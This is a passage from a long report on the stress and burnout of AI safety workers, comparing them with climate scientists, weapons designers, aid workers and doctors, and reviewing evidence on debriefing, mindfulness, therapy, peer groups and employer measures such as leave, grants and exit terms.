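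But the public worries more about other effects of AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites a survey by Anthropic in which 64% of people were concerned about lost jobs and 27% about AI that escapes human control, which came last. People are therefore more likely to change the subject when AI safety workers discuss their work than to send them death threats. This may explain why people like Chang feel alone at a birthday party. But hostility could grow quickly, as it did for COVID-19 researchers, because AI safety workers who argue for strict laws could make powerful enemies.

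**How much can one worker change?** Billions of people contribute to climate change, while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. *Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that this could make AI the easier problem to solve. It could also make it harder for people to stop working, because a single researcher might find a method that every major company adopts. Rodriguez describes feeling that time spent on board games or holidays is time not spent reducing the risk, and Greenberg thinks some people compete over who can push themselves hardest. Gorski heard much the same from social justice activists, so people can fall into this habit without believing they have great influence, though that belief makes the habit easier to justify.

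Some researchers now think the technical problem is not the main obstacle. Dahlgren quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, as saying that about 40 things, none of them especially hard, would probably remove much of the danger if somebody did them. If he is right, many AI safety workers have the same grounds for moral distress as the Swiss climate scientists who complained about governments.

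AI safety researchers can find out whether a training method makes a model refuse more dangerous requests, but not whether it made a catastrophe less likely. If no catastrophe has happened by 2040, their work may have prevented one, or the danger may never have been real. Nuclear deterrence has the same problem, although weapons designers could see from test explosions that they were good at their jobs. By contrast, a public health department that runs a vaccination clinic can see within weeks whether fewer people fall ill.

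The lack of feedback may also contribute to imposter syndrome. One newcomer commented under Ivanov's post that critics can attack any piece of work heavily because nobody has a great solution, whereas in other fields a modest contribution still counts as a contribution. That leaves criticism from colleagues as almost the only measure of success. Even so, according to Rodriguez, some people in the Clearer Thinking survey said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety.

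### Helping to build what one fears

The remaining two rows, on contributing to the harm and on secrecy, matter most for people who work at AI companies. A safety researcher's work there may keep a dangerous model from reaching the public, but it can also make the next model easier to sell and so help pay for a more powerful one. People outside the companies also face this problem to some extent, because critics within the field say that some of their research gives the companies a good reputation they don't deserve.

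In July 2026 many AI company employees said in a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that the industry might have to slow down (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling how fast automated AI research advances. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted the ability to slow down if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signers included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

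Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the signers acknowledged that no single company could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. An employee who accepts this view can't fix the problem by persuading her boss. If her company pauses for six months while its rivals continue, she may have handed the lead to less careful people, but if it continues too, she is contributing to the race that worries her.

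The letter is therefore evidence of conditions that could cause moral distress, but not that anyone felt it. Some signers may have been frightened, while others may have signed and thought no more about it.

Signing the letter also took less courage than it might appear. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures a day after the launch and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape it. An employee who signs a statement her chief executive supports is in a very different position from Hugh DeWitt at Livermore, whose public criticism did not help his career.

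Employees who wrote an earlier letter had to object without that support. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. Six of the 13 stayed anonymous, The Hill reported. Such agreements are much weaker than the laws that protect nuclear secrets, and people don't go to prison for talking about an unreleased chatbot. But the agreements can still keep employees from telling a partner, a friend or a therapist about the part of the job that bothers them most.

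Other employees have left and explained why. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, published his resignation letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. The same week, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI, objecting in the New York Times to its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. She was concerned about the company's business and its users' privacy, not human extinction.

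Neither account should be treated as evidence about the person's health. People can resign on principle while healthy, or stay for years while exhausted without telling anyone. Public resignations are also a poor guide to attrition, since someone who leaves because of insomnia has no reason to announce it. Outsiders could tell whether safety staff are leaving in unusual numbers only if companies published departures from their safety teams alongside those from their other research teams.

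### The closest match for each kind of worker

**Researchers outside the companies** most resemble climate scientists, particularly those who work with computer models. Both groups study a danger, publish what they find and watch other people decide what to do about it. Junior researchers in both fields also go from one short contract to the next. The two fields differ most in their level of scientific agreement. Marta may despair of her minister, but she knows that nearly all her colleagues accept that human activity is warming the climate. An AI safety researcher can meet several experts in a single computer science department who think her main concern is exaggerated. The climate literature offers little guidance on living with that kind of doubt.

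**Campaigners** resemble both anti-nuclear activists and climate activists. The threat they face is most like nuclear war, since it is vast and invisible and might happen suddenly or never, but Fiske's review of research on anti-nuclear activists has little on people who campaign full-time. AI safety campaigners' daily work is closer to that of the climate activists in Austria, who felt they were working against a deadline with far too few people. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, AI safety doesn't yet have a broad movement behind it. A small movement leaves each campaigner with more to do and fewer people to hand it to, as the Austrians found.

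**Employees of AI companies** are most like nuclear weapons scientists. Both do absorbing technical work in close teams, with good pay and much secrecy, and some think the result could be disastrous. They also spend their days with others who have made the same choice, and being around such people calmed even a visitor at Livermore.

The designers Gusterson met, though, mostly believed that their weapons prevented war. The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" agreed that their industry may need to slow down. They are more like Joseph Rotblat, who kept working at Los Alamos for months after he began to doubt the reason for it. But they can leave more easily than he did, because no intelligence chief will order them to keep quiet about why they left, and rival companies are keen to hire them. Moving to a rival may not help much, however, if they are troubled by the race between companies.

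**Testers who see disturbing material** are most like content moderators and, among the occupations in the table, most like aid workers, who are also exposed to other people's suffering. Aid workers try to relieve harm that has already begun, while testers have to provoke a model into giving cruel answers and may feel partly responsible for them. Testers may also have a new model to test within weeks, whereas aid workers go home when an assignment ends.

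This match doesn't cover all testers. People who check whether a model can break into computer networks may never see anything upsetting, and any worry they have is about what the results mean. Testers employed by a government, such as the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, can't choose when the next model arrives, just as public health officials in 2021 couldn't choose when the next wave of infection came. In both jobs, politicians may ignore the findings.

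## Therapy, debriefing, peer groups and personal coping: what works and what transfers

People in AI safety who are struggling can try several remedies that don't depend on their employer. Researchers have tested a few of these properly, though in burn patients, accident victims and ordinary employees rather than in AI safety workers. One of them, psychological debriefing, had no benefit and may do harm.

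### Why psychological debriefing failed

Psychological debriefing is a structured session held soon after a shocking event. The leader usually asks people what happened, then what they thought and felt, explains that such reactions are normal, and helps them plan for the days ahead. Supporters hoped it would prevent PTSD, and some banks and British police forces made it compulsory.

*Psychological debriefing for preventing post traumatic stress disorder (PTSD)* (Rose, Bisson and colleagues, 2002), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, covered 15 randomised trials of single debriefing sessions. Most of the trials were of poor quality, and only nine had data the team could use in its calculations. People who had a session had no less PTSD, depression or anxiety afterwards than people who had none. The full results show a difference after one to four months that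 could easily be due to chance, but the abstract omits a minus sign, which makes it look like clear harm.

The most worrying result came from *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (Bisson, Jenkins and colleagues, 1997), which randomly assigned 133 adults to a debriefing session or no debriefing. An interviewer who didn't know which group each person had been in saw 110 of them again. After 13 months, 16 people in the debriefed group (26%) had PTSD, compared with four (9%) in the control group. At the control group's rate, the debriefed group would have had five or six cases, so debriefing appears to have caused about ten more.

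But the debriefed patients had worse burns and more distress from the start, and both made a poor outcome more likely. Chance can produce such differences in a small randomized trial. Rose and colleagues add that adjusting for initial distress didn't change the result, but that initial distress predicted a poor outcome much better than debriefing did. Some of the ten extra patients would probably have developed PTSD anyway. The trial is therefore good evidence that debriefing didn't help, but weaker evidence that it did harm.

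Two other trials suggest that debriefing may be worst for the people who seem to need it most. *Should we debrief and counsel people who have had psychological shock?* (Del Mar, 2002) describes a trial of 106 people admitted to an Oxford hospital after road accidents. According to Rose and colleagues, patients who were very distressed at first were worse off three years later if they had been debriefed, while debriefing made no difference to the rest. That comparison seems to involve only about 16 people. *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma* (2006) reports a trial in which 236 survivors of a recent trauma had a session about their emotions, an informational session or no session. The groups did equally well overall, but people who were very on edge at the start had more PTSD symptoms six weeks after the emotional session than similar people who had no session.

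Debriefing probably seemed to work because most people recover without help. Suppose 100 firefighters attend a terrible fire, 40 have nightmares a week later, and 10 still have them after a year. If all 100 went through debriefing, the organiser would see 30 recoveries and might credit the session, with no comparison group to show that the same 30 people would have recovered anyway.

Rose and colleagues suggest several reasons why single-session debriefing might do harm. Therapists who treat PTSD also ask patients to relive the event, but repeatedly, until the memory becomes less frightening. A single session may stir up the memory and end before that happens. It may also teach people to expect symptoms, or interfere with those who would have coped by putting the event out of their minds. The trials don't show which explanation is right.

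*Multiple session early psychological interventions for the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Roberts, Kitchiner and colleagues, 2019), a later Cochrane review, found some benefits from offering several sessions, but the evidence was too weak to recommend them for everyone who has been through a trauma. Rose and colleagues suggest checking on people later and treating those who have symptoms.

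An AI safety team would probably debrief as a group, but Rose and colleagues couldn't judge whether group sessions work. One trial they describe compared group debriefing, stress education and no intervention among 1,050 soldiers on a peacekeeping mission, and found no differences.

Debriefing is a poor match for most distress in AI safety because it is meant for a single shock, while the most common complaint is that people can't stop thinking about work. After an event like the break-in at Hugging Face, a company needs a meeting about what went wrong, but it shouldn't add a compulsory session about feelings. A manager could instead ask each person a month later how they are sleeping, and help anyone who is struggling find treatment.

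### What AI testers could borrow

Pendse and colleagues propose ways to protect red-teamers' mental health, based on what people do in the four professions in the table.

| Profession | What people in it do | Version for AI testers |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Step out of the role after a performance and discuss how it felt | Think of the malicious user as a separate person, and test under a different computer profile |
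| Therapists | See each case as part of a larger effort, and take on varied cases | See testing as part of a shared effort to make AI safe, and move between projects |
| Conflict photographers | Learn their own signs of strain, limit their exposure, and use small rituals before and after viewing images | Watch for signs such as poor sleep or heavier drinking, and picture bulletproof glass in front of the screen |
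| Content moderators | Keep an emotional distance at work but stay sensitive to distress in everyday life | Try to keep the same balance |

Pendse and colleagues didn't test any of these supports on red-teamers, and it isn't clear how many red-teamers need them. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that there is little empirical research on how the work affects people. Red-teamers in a study by Anthropic felt positive about their tasks, but those interviewed by another team felt worse about themselves the better they were at the job.

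Limiting exposure to distressing material has the best support. In the survey of 188 content moderators that Pendse and colleagues cite, those who saw such material more often were also more distressed. A separate computer profile costs almost nothing, so a company can try one without waiting for a study of whether it works. The most doubtful suggestion is to present testing as "bearing witness" to harms that AI could cause. This may give the work more meaning, but it could persuade somebody to stay in a job that is making them ill.

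Pendse and colleagues call the actors' conversations "debriefing", but these differ from the treatment that failed. Actors meet regularly to talk about playing a part, and nobody takes them back through a recent trauma. But a tester who describes the week's worst output to colleagues has to relive it and exposes them to it too. The paper suggests that an organisation like an actors' union could bargain for a minimum debriefing time. Employers should guarantee that time but let each tester decide whether to talk.

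### Why a survey and trials disagree about well-being programmes

Many employers offer mindfulness courses, resilience training or well-being apps. Fleming's *Employee well-being outcomes from individual-level mental health interventions* compared participants in such programmes with non-participants, using survey answers from 46,336 British workers in 233 organisations. Participants were no better off on any of several measures of well-being. The survey covered 11 kinds of programme, and the main results held across job levels and industries, according to the Wellbeing Research Centre's *"More ambition" needed to improve workplace wellbeing, research suggests* (2024).

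Results from randomised trials of mindfulness look much better. *Mindfulness-based interventions in the workplace* (Lomas, 2019) combined 35 trials and found a moderate reduction in stress, of 0.57 standard deviations, enough to leave the average participant less stressed than about 72% of the comparison group. The effect on burnout was smaller, at 0.36 standard deviations, which leaves the average participant less burned out than about 64% of the comparison group. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of workplace mindfulness training randomized controlled trials* (2019) also found benefits after training, though many of its 23 studies are probably among Lomas's 35.

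Both results could be correct, because stressed people have more reason to sign up. Suppose people who join a course start with an average stress score of 60, while their colleagues average 50. If the course lowers stress by ten points, both groups will average 50 afterwards, and a survey will show participants no better off than their colleagues. A trial that gave the course to a random half of the people who wanted it would show the benefit, with an average score of 50 for that half and 60 for the rest. In Fleming's survey, participants in some programmes were slightly worse off than non-participants, which the Wellbeing Research Centre attributes to the kind of people who joined.

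The trials probably make the programmes look better than they are in everyday use. Participants know whether they have had the course, and some may rate their stress lower because they hoped it would help. They have also agreed to attend, whereas many employees given a free app never use it. Fleming considered the problem of who signs up and still concluded that the programmes don't give workers what they need to meet the demands of their jobs. His survey can't prove this, but employers should not assume from the trials that an app will make their workforce healthier.

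An AI safety organisation could reasonably offer a well-taught mindfulness course to staff who want one, particularly those who can't stop thinking about work. The course won't remove sources of stress such as three-month contracts. Training fellowships could test it cheaply by randomly choosing which volunteers take it first and which wait.

### Therapy for a fear that may be correct

Psychological treatments work for many people with anxiety disorders or depression. Cognitive behavioural therapy in particular has done well in many randomised trials. Rose and colleagues contrast this success with the failure of debriefing, and warn that a treatment for a disorder may not prevent it. An AI safety researcher with major depression has good reason to try ordinary treatment now, whether or not AI is part of the cause.

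There is much less evidence on therapy for distress about a real threat in people without a disorder, and nobody seems to have run a trial of therapy for fear of AI. Cognitive behavioural therapists often ask patients to compare what they fear with the evidence, which is harder when the fear may be correct. The therapist may end up debating AI forecasts or may dismiss the fear, as one therapist did with Ivanov's client Bella.

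Other parts of the therapy don't depend on the fear being false. A therapist can help a client keep regular hours, set aside half an hour a day for worrying, or resume neglected friendships. Therapists already treat anxiety in people with cancer, whose fear of dying may be realistic.

*How to deal with burnout on a burning planet* (Davenport, 2026) includes a letter to a climate therapist's advice column from a 31-year-old who had twice driven to a canvassing event and left without getting out of the car. The writer had come to believe that nothing they did could make a difference, and couldn't tell whether this was clarity or fear. Someone in AI safety could easily write a similar letter. A therapist could help without knowing how much one canvasser can achieve, because they can still see that the client is avoiding things and could suggest staying for ten minutes next time. If the client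 tries canvassing and still thinks it is pointless, that opinion deserves more weight than the one they held before trying it.

A lack of therapists may not be the main obstacle. A coach in the effective altruism community wrote in 2026 that one directory listed 80 providers, but that only about a dozen people had contacted the coach about coaching in nearly five years, not counting enquiries at conferences. This is one coach, who admits to not advertising much. Someone in AI safety had searched such directories and not found them very helpful, so the difficulty may lie in matching clients with therapists. Uptake was also low among American public health staff: only 12% of those with access to free counselling used it.

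### What clients can say under a confidentiality agreement

Therapists have to keep their clients' secrets, but this doesn't release a client from a promise of confidentiality to an employer. Suppose Daniel, an engineer at an AI company, knows that an unreleased model failed a safety test and that his managers plan to release it anyway. He can tell a therapist that he sleeps badly, is angry with his manager and feels ashamed of saying nothing, which is enough for the therapist to treat his insomnia. But he may be lying awake wondering whether his alarm is proportionate and whether he has done what he could, and the therapist will find it hard to help him work that out if he can't describe the test.

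It's unclear how often confidentiality agreements keep people from discussing the substance of their stress with an outside therapist. When a 2026 forum post said that they do, a reader asked whether OpenAI really forbids this or whether the problem was hypothetical. Cautious researchers may also tell a therapist less than their contracts allow, because AI safety has an informal norm against spreading information that could help someone do harm.

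Companies could remove much of the uncertainty by stating in the agreement what employees may tell a licensed therapist. Pendse and colleagues note that agreements typically cover the weaknesses testers find but may not cover how the work made them feel. If their agreements don't cover feelings, testers from rival companies could discuss their nightmares without mentioning the prompts that caused them. They should check the wording first, since they could lose their jobs over a mistake.

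Support could also come from inside the company. Pendse and colleagues suggest employing current and former testers part-time to notice when colleagues are struggling and direct them to help. These testers already understand the work and know its confidential details. But employees may hide symptoms from anyone who also works for their boss, as some aid workers may have done when psychologists interviewed them at their employer's office. Employees could discuss both their work and their symptoms with an outside therapist who has signed the company's confidentiality agreement and tells managers nothing about clients, provided they trust the therapist to keep that promise.

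### Peer groups and the danger of a single circle

Peer groups are inexpensive, and they directly address loneliness, a common complaint among people in AI safety who live far from its main centres. The evidence that they improve mental health is weak. Aid workers with more social support were less depressed, but this was already true before they left home. Seven climate scientists who spent two days in group therapy appreciated it, and many people have found Joanna Macy's despair workshops moving, but neither had a comparison group.

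In parts of AI safety, a person's colleagues, friends and housemates may be the same people, and they could easily make up that person's support group too. A reader of the 2026 forum post called this overlap a recipe for a cult, citing criticism in Asterisk magazine of the rationalists, a community with close ties to AI safety.

The objection holds even for groups that are far from being cults. A research fellow who tells her group about her panic attacks may have to ask one of its members for a job later that week. If she leaves AI safety, she could lose her income, her friends and her support group at once, much as Rose, the Austrian climate activist, lost most of her friends when police cleared her camp. If everyone in the group expects a catastrophe by 2033, they may not notice when one member's fear has gone far beyond the evidence. Gusterson's nightmares about nuclear war stopped after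 he had lived among calm people, and living among frightened people could have the opposite effect.

The simplest precaution is to form peer groups across several employers and leave out managers and anyone who awards grants. Members also need friends who have nothing to do with AI. An ordinary local sports team would provide exercise, company and a chance to meet such friends. One forum user suggested teams for AI safety people in the San Francisco Bay Area, but these would offer only the exercise and company.

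People who dislike talking about their feelings might prefer a group that meets to solve work problems. A commenter from another safety-critical industry recalled regular meetings where people from different organisations worked through shared technical problems. The meetings weren't meant as emotional support, but they made the commenter feel less alone with difficult safety problems. AI safety staff could hold similar meetings if their companies agreed on what they may discuss.

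### Distance, news, humour, hope and grief

Climate scientists and activists describe their personal coping methods mostly in interviews, so there is little evidence that any of the methods work. Some still seem much better suited to AI safety than others.

Keeping work out of evenings and weekends is probably the most useful coping habit, because it addresses the most common complaint. People in AI safety still share C. S. Lewis's 1948 advice that if the atomic bomb is coming, it should find us "doing sensible and human things". Lewis was writing for readers who could do little about the bomb, whereas an AI safety researcher may think that another hour of work could help. Someone who expects a crisis within two years can reasonably work harder than someone who expects it in 20. But if the crisis comes later than she expects, she may be worn out by then.

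Distance becomes dangerous when people stop thinking about what their work is for, as Carol Cohn did when she learned the language of nuclear strategy. The risk is greatest at AI companies, where an employee may be helping to build what she fears. She could follow Lizka's advice to write down what would make her leave, and reread it every six months.

How much news people can safely ignore depends on their job. A researcher who studies how models arrive at their answers can probably read a weekly summary and lose nothing. A government adviser needs to follow events more closely, but a policy team could take turns following the news so that nobody has to check it at midnight. A researcher who follows less news might spend months on a problem that a new model has made irrelevant, but they can ask a colleague who knows the project to interrupt them if something important happens.

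Dark humour transfers less well, because climate scientists used it mainly to cope with public attacks, and AI safety has had few of those so far. People in AI safety joke about companies that build the "Torment Nexus", an invention from an imaginary novel that warned against building it. The joke may help colleagues admit that they are worried, but it can also make a frightened newcomer think that everyone else finds the subject funny. Whoever tells it should be willing to talk seriously about the subject too.

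Hope based on evidence is harder to find in AI safety than in climate science, because nobody can measure whether a catastrophe has become less likely. Researchers can base their hope on smaller things, such as a test that caught a dangerous fault before release. One forum user proposed a newsletter of good news for the field. It could cheer people up, but it would give them a false picture if it left out the bad news. Employees of AI companies should be especially careful, because they have a financial reason to believe things are going well.

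Voicing grief calls for the most caution of these methods. Ethan Welty could grieve for Alaskan ice that was already lost, but people in AI safety would mostly be grieving for a future they may not lose. Talking about this can be a relief, especially for someone whose family changes the subject. But a group that mourns together every week may start to treat the catastrophe as certain, and its members may give up on pensions, plans for children or the work itself. The debriefing trials are also a reason never to press anyone to join in.

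## Workload, leave, job security and protection by employers: what works and what transfers

AI safety researchers can learn to switch off in the evening, but they depend on employers and funders for grant extensions and holiday cover. Most research on whether such changes by employers and funders reduce burnout comes from hospitals. It suggests that they help, possibly more than courses for individuals do, but the best trials are few and small, and hardly any took place outside health care.

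### How much burnout programmes help doctors

West, Dyrbye and colleagues (2016), in *Interventions to prevent and reduce physician burnout*, combined 15 randomised trials with 37 other studies, most of which compared doctors before and after a programme without a control group. Overall burnout fell from 54% to 44% in the 14 studies that reported it. Changes to the organisation, such as shorter shifts, reduced overall burnout more than programmes for individuals did. The two approaches had similar effects on the separate scores for exhaustion and depersonalisation.

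Most of the evidence for the ten-point fall comes from the weaker studies. Overall burnout fell by six points in the five randomised trials that reported it, but the true effect could be anything from a 19-point fall to a 7-point rise. Across all the trials, only three tested a change to the organisation.

*Controlled Interventions to Reduce Burnout in Physicians* (Panagioti, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2017) includes only studies with a control group, 19 in all, covering 1,550 doctors. It reports results as standardised mean differences so that studies using different questionnaires can be combined. A standardised mean difference is the average score of the doctors in the programme minus the average of the control group, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. Panagioti and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of about nine points on the Maslach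 exhaustion scale, which runs from 0 to 54, so a programme that leaves doctors four points less exhausted than the control group has an effect of about −0.45. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Group | Estimated exhaustion score | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| No programme | 17.9 | |
| Training or support for individual doctors | 16.2 | −0.18 |
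| Changes to the organisation | 13.9 | −0.45 |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average doctor after an organisational change was less exhausted than about 67% of the control group. For individual programmes, the figure is 57%.

Some changes worked much better than others. In one trial in intensive care units, having extra specialists cover the nights for a doctor who would otherwise have been on call at home all week had an effect of −0.95. Changing workflow and improving communication in clinics also worked well. But shorter overnight shifts for trainees had an effect of only −0.10, and five hours of protected sleep had an effect of −0.24. Both effects are small enough that they could be due to chance.

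The comparison between organisational and individual programmes is also less reliable than the trials themselves, because nobody randomly assigned hospitals to one kind or the other. Hospitals willing to rewrite their rotas may differ from those that offer a course. Researchers also disagree about how to classify programmes. One trial gave doctors an hour of paid time every other week for a discussion group. West and colleagues counted it as an individual programme, and Panagioti and colleagues as an organisational one. Its effect was only −0.22, so reclassifying it wouldn't eliminate the difference between the two groups.

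Newer reviews haven't settled the matter. In *Prevention of burnout syndrome in physicians*, Krebs, Jung and Arrich (2025) found an overall effect of −0.32, which shrank to −0.16 when they left out trials with a high risk of bias. Only two of the trials they reviewed tested an organisational programme, and they recommend more research on such programmes. They excluded trials that randomise whole clinics or hospitals, which is the most natural way to test a new rota.

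Bes, Shoman and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational interventions and occupational burnout*, searched for studies of organisational programmes in any occupation and found 13. The average effect on exhaustion was −0.30 overall, −0.44 in the two studies that focused on workload (one of which increased clinic staffing by half), and −0.54 in two studies that combined organisational changes with help for individuals. They rated the quality of this evidence as very low.

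Goetzel, Fazen and colleagues (2026) give the most sceptical assessment in *What do we really know about addressing burnout among healthcare workers?*, a commentary on their own review of 72 studies of organisational programmes. Most training programmes made no clear difference, and neither did daily team meetings or awards for good work. Regular discussion groups for colleagues looked more promising. In one trial, 125 doctors either met in small groups every two weeks for six months or went on a waiting list. Six months after the meetings ended, the share with high depersonalisation had fallen by 11.4 percentage points among those who met and risen by 2 percentage points among the rest. This is better evidence for peer groups than anything from climate science or activism. But several similar trials found no improvement in exhaustion, and burned-out doctors may have been less likely to return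 the later questionnaires.

### Whether findings on doctors apply to researchers

Of the 13 studies that Bes and colleagues found, 12 were in health care and one was of logistics workers. *Effectiveness of Organizational Interventions to Reduce Burnout in the Workplace* (Araújo, Bártolo and colleagues, 2026) covers 11 studies, and the only one outside health care tested an online course for factory and other industrial employees. The review counts mindfulness training and even listening to music as organisational programmes, so its favourable conclusion provides little evidence on workload or contracts.

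A hospital can shorten a doctor's week by giving her patients to a colleague when her shift ends. An AI safety researcher often has nobody who can take over a half-finished experiment, so a week off may only delay the work. She may also keep thinking about it during her time off, whatever her schedule. Hospital trials are therefore more relevant to teams that share tasks, such as those that test models before release, than to a researcher on an individual grant.

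Trainee doctors have more in common with AI safety fellows, since both depend on senior colleagues for their next post. *Factors Associated With Burnout and Stress in Trainee Physicians* combined 48 studies of 36,266 trainees. Those who reported bad working conditions, such as excessive demands, were about twice as likely to report burnout or stress, though burnout may also have led them to rate their conditions more harshly.

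Cutting an excessive workload would probably make AI safety staff less exhausted too, but the size of the effect in doctors is a poor guide to its size in researchers. None of these reviews can show what a longer grant would do.

### How aid organisations look after their staff

Aid agencies can't remove the danger from a war zone, so they try to manage the whole assignment around it. Antares Foundation's *Managing stress in humanitarian workers* (2012) sets out eight principles, which roughly follow the course of a contract:

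1. Policy: the agency commits itself in writing to reducing stress.
2. Screening and assessing: it considers whether a person is fit for the particular posting.
3. Preparation and training: staff learn what to expect and how to handle it.
4. Monitoring: managers regularly check how people are coping.
5. Ongoing support: the agency helps with everyday strain, including through time off and better teamwork.
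6. Crisis support: staff get specific help after a shocking event.
7. End of assignment: the agency prepares people for leaving and going home.
8. After the assignment: former staff can still get help.

The Antares Foundation intends the principles to cover national as well as international staff, and people in offices as well as in the field.

Many agencies also make rest compulsory. The United Nations typically sends international staff in its hardest postings away for about a week every six to twelve weeks. Agencies move people out of these postings sooner than out of comfortable ones. National staff may get neither a break abroad nor a new posting.

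Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of the eight principles as a package, of compulsory rest breaks or of limits on deployment, so the evidence for them is indirect. In the Médecins Sans Frontières cohort, each extra month away was associated with higher odds of worsening depression. That is a reason to keep assignments short, although people who take long assignments may differ from those who take short ones. Some people's symptoms kept rising after they got home, which supports contacting them again later, but no study shows that a phone call two months later would have helped.

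Screening and crisis support, which are also part of the package, need care. Screening can exclude people who would have coped and gives applicants a reason to hide past illness. Crisis support should not mean a compulsory debriefing session, since the trials of single sessions found no benefit. An agency with 40 field offices could test its rest policy fairly easily by randomly assigning 20 to send staff on leave every six weeks and 20 every ten weeks, then comparing exhaustion and departures after a year.

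The last two principles would suit AI safety fellowships. A fellow may lose her income, her desk and most of her colleagues on the day the fellowship ends. Programme staff could discuss her next step with her a month before that day and call her two months after it, when she might be unemployed and have nobody to talk to about it.

### Dennis v Norwegian Refugee Council

An employer's duty of care is its legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect staff from foreseeable harm. Failing to take those steps is negligence, and a much more serious failure is gross negligence.

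On 29 June 2012, Steve Dennis, a Canadian employee of the Norwegian Refugee Council, was helping with a visit by senior guests to a refugee camp in Dadaab, Kenya. Armed men attacked the group, wounded Dennis and abducted him and three colleagues. Kenyan forces and a local militia freed them four days later, according to the aid-agency security forum GISF (2016). Dennis said that a leg injury and PTSD had since limited the work he could do.

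He sued in Oslo. At the trial, the Norwegian Refugee Council admitted negligence but denied gross negligence, according to HR Reporter's *Agency admits negligence in kidnapping*. Its staff had produced about 130 recommendations for improving security. In *NRC is taken to court*, published before the trial, the charity had also acknowledged weaknesses in how it cared for staff after the attack.

On 25 November 2015, Oslo District Court found the charity grossly negligent. The judges considered a kidnapping in Dadaab foreseeable and thought the charity could have done more to reduce the risk. They awarded Dennis 4.4 million Norwegian crowns (about $507,000), according to D’Urso (2015), in *Court rules Norway aid agency “grossly negligent” over Kenya kidnap*.

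The ruling alarmed other aid agencies. A colleague kidnapped with Dennis wrote in a Norwegian newspaper that it meant agencies had to take responsibility for overseas staff just as companies must, newsinenglish.no reported. Sandvik (2019), in *Humanitarians in court*, treats the case as part of a wider change in which the duty of care is becoming a legal matter and altering what aid workers and their employers expect of each other. But a district court's decision under Norwegian law doesn't bind courts elsewhere. The case also concerned a physical attack, so it doesn't establish that an employer must compensate someone whose job has made them afraid of human extinction.

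AI safety employers can still learn from the question of what was foreseeable. A company that hires people to read descriptions of child abuse for eight hours a day can foresee that some will suffer. If a campaign group's spokesperson forwards three death threats to her manager, the group can foresee that she might be attacked. The ruling is less help to people on fellowships and individual grants, because they may not have an employer in the legal sense. Whoever pays them should say in writing who is responsible for their safety.

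### Which employer measures suit AI safety

Employers should start with hours and leave, because many people in the field can't switch off and cutting workload has some support from trials. A generous leave policy isn't enough if nobody covers the work, as many American public health staff found. An AI safety organisation could name a deputy for each urgent task and postpone the rest of an absent person's work instead of letting it accumulate. It could also close completely for two weeks a year, since activists often feel guilty about resting and it is easier to rest when nobody else is working.

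Shorter hours can do harm if nobody plans the handover. West and colleagues found four studies in which limiting American trainee doctors' hours had drawbacks, including worse ratings of trainees' skills and concerns about patient care. An AI testing team that changes shifts every eight hours could miss a pattern that one tired person would have noticed, so it needs good notes and some overlap between shifts.

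Nobody seems to have tested whether longer grants improve researchers' mental health, but they deserve a trial because they would remove a source of strain that therapy can't. The drawback is that a funder that supports 20 researchers at a time makes 40 awards a year with six-month grants but only ten with two-year grants, so fewer newcomers get a chance to prove themselves and each poor choice lasts longer. A funder could keep first grants short and offer two years after that. It could also tell people six months before the money runs out whether it will renew, which would only require earlier paperwork and would give rejected researchers time to find a job.

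**Clear roles.** None of the trials described here tested clear job descriptions on their own. The closest evidence comes from programmes in which staff identified and helped to fix problems in their work. Bes and colleagues found that these programmes had an effect of −0.34 on exhaustion. In AI safety, the most useful thing to clarify is probably where a person's responsibility ends. A tester should know whether her job is to report a dangerous result or to persuade the company to act on it, and who decides if she and the product team disagree. Otherwise she may blame herself for a release she had no power to stop.

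**Support from managers.** Goetzel and colleagues found better results from a full year of direct, structured contact between supervisors and staff than from occasional gestures. An AI safety manager could spend half an hour with each person every two weeks and ask what work they should drop. This takes little time and is worth doing on modest evidence, but only if the manager has the authority to remove that work. Organisations that promote a good researcher to run a team should also reduce her research load, or she will cancel these meetings first. Paid time for discussion groups is also worth copying, provided managers stay out of them.

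**Security for people under threat.** Most AI safety staff don't need protection, so employers should concentrate on protecting those who campaign, testify or appear in the media. Very few harassed COVID-19 researchers got security or legal help from their employers. An organisation can decide in advance who will read abusive messages, who will call the police, and who will pay for a hotel if someone publishes an employee's home address. These arrangements should cover freelance spokespeople as well as permanent staff. No trial has tested them, but employers needn't wait for one before moving a threatened employee somewhere safe.

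**Safe ways to object or leave.** There is no trial evidence on these measures either, but a mindfulness course can't end moral distress while the obstacle that causes it remains. An employee needs someone outside her chain of command who can investigate an objection and has to answer it by a fixed date. A hotline that never changes a decision could make her more cynical. She should also be able to decline a project she considers dangerous and move to another without losing pay. Companies would have to limit this right, or nobody might be left to do unpopular but necessary safety tests.

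Employees must also be able to afford to leave. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Terms like these can keep a troubled employee in her job, or keep her quiet after she leaves. Abolishing them has the clearest case of all the measures here, because employees benefit immediately and the company gives up only a means of pressure it should not have.

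### Can an urgent field afford rest?

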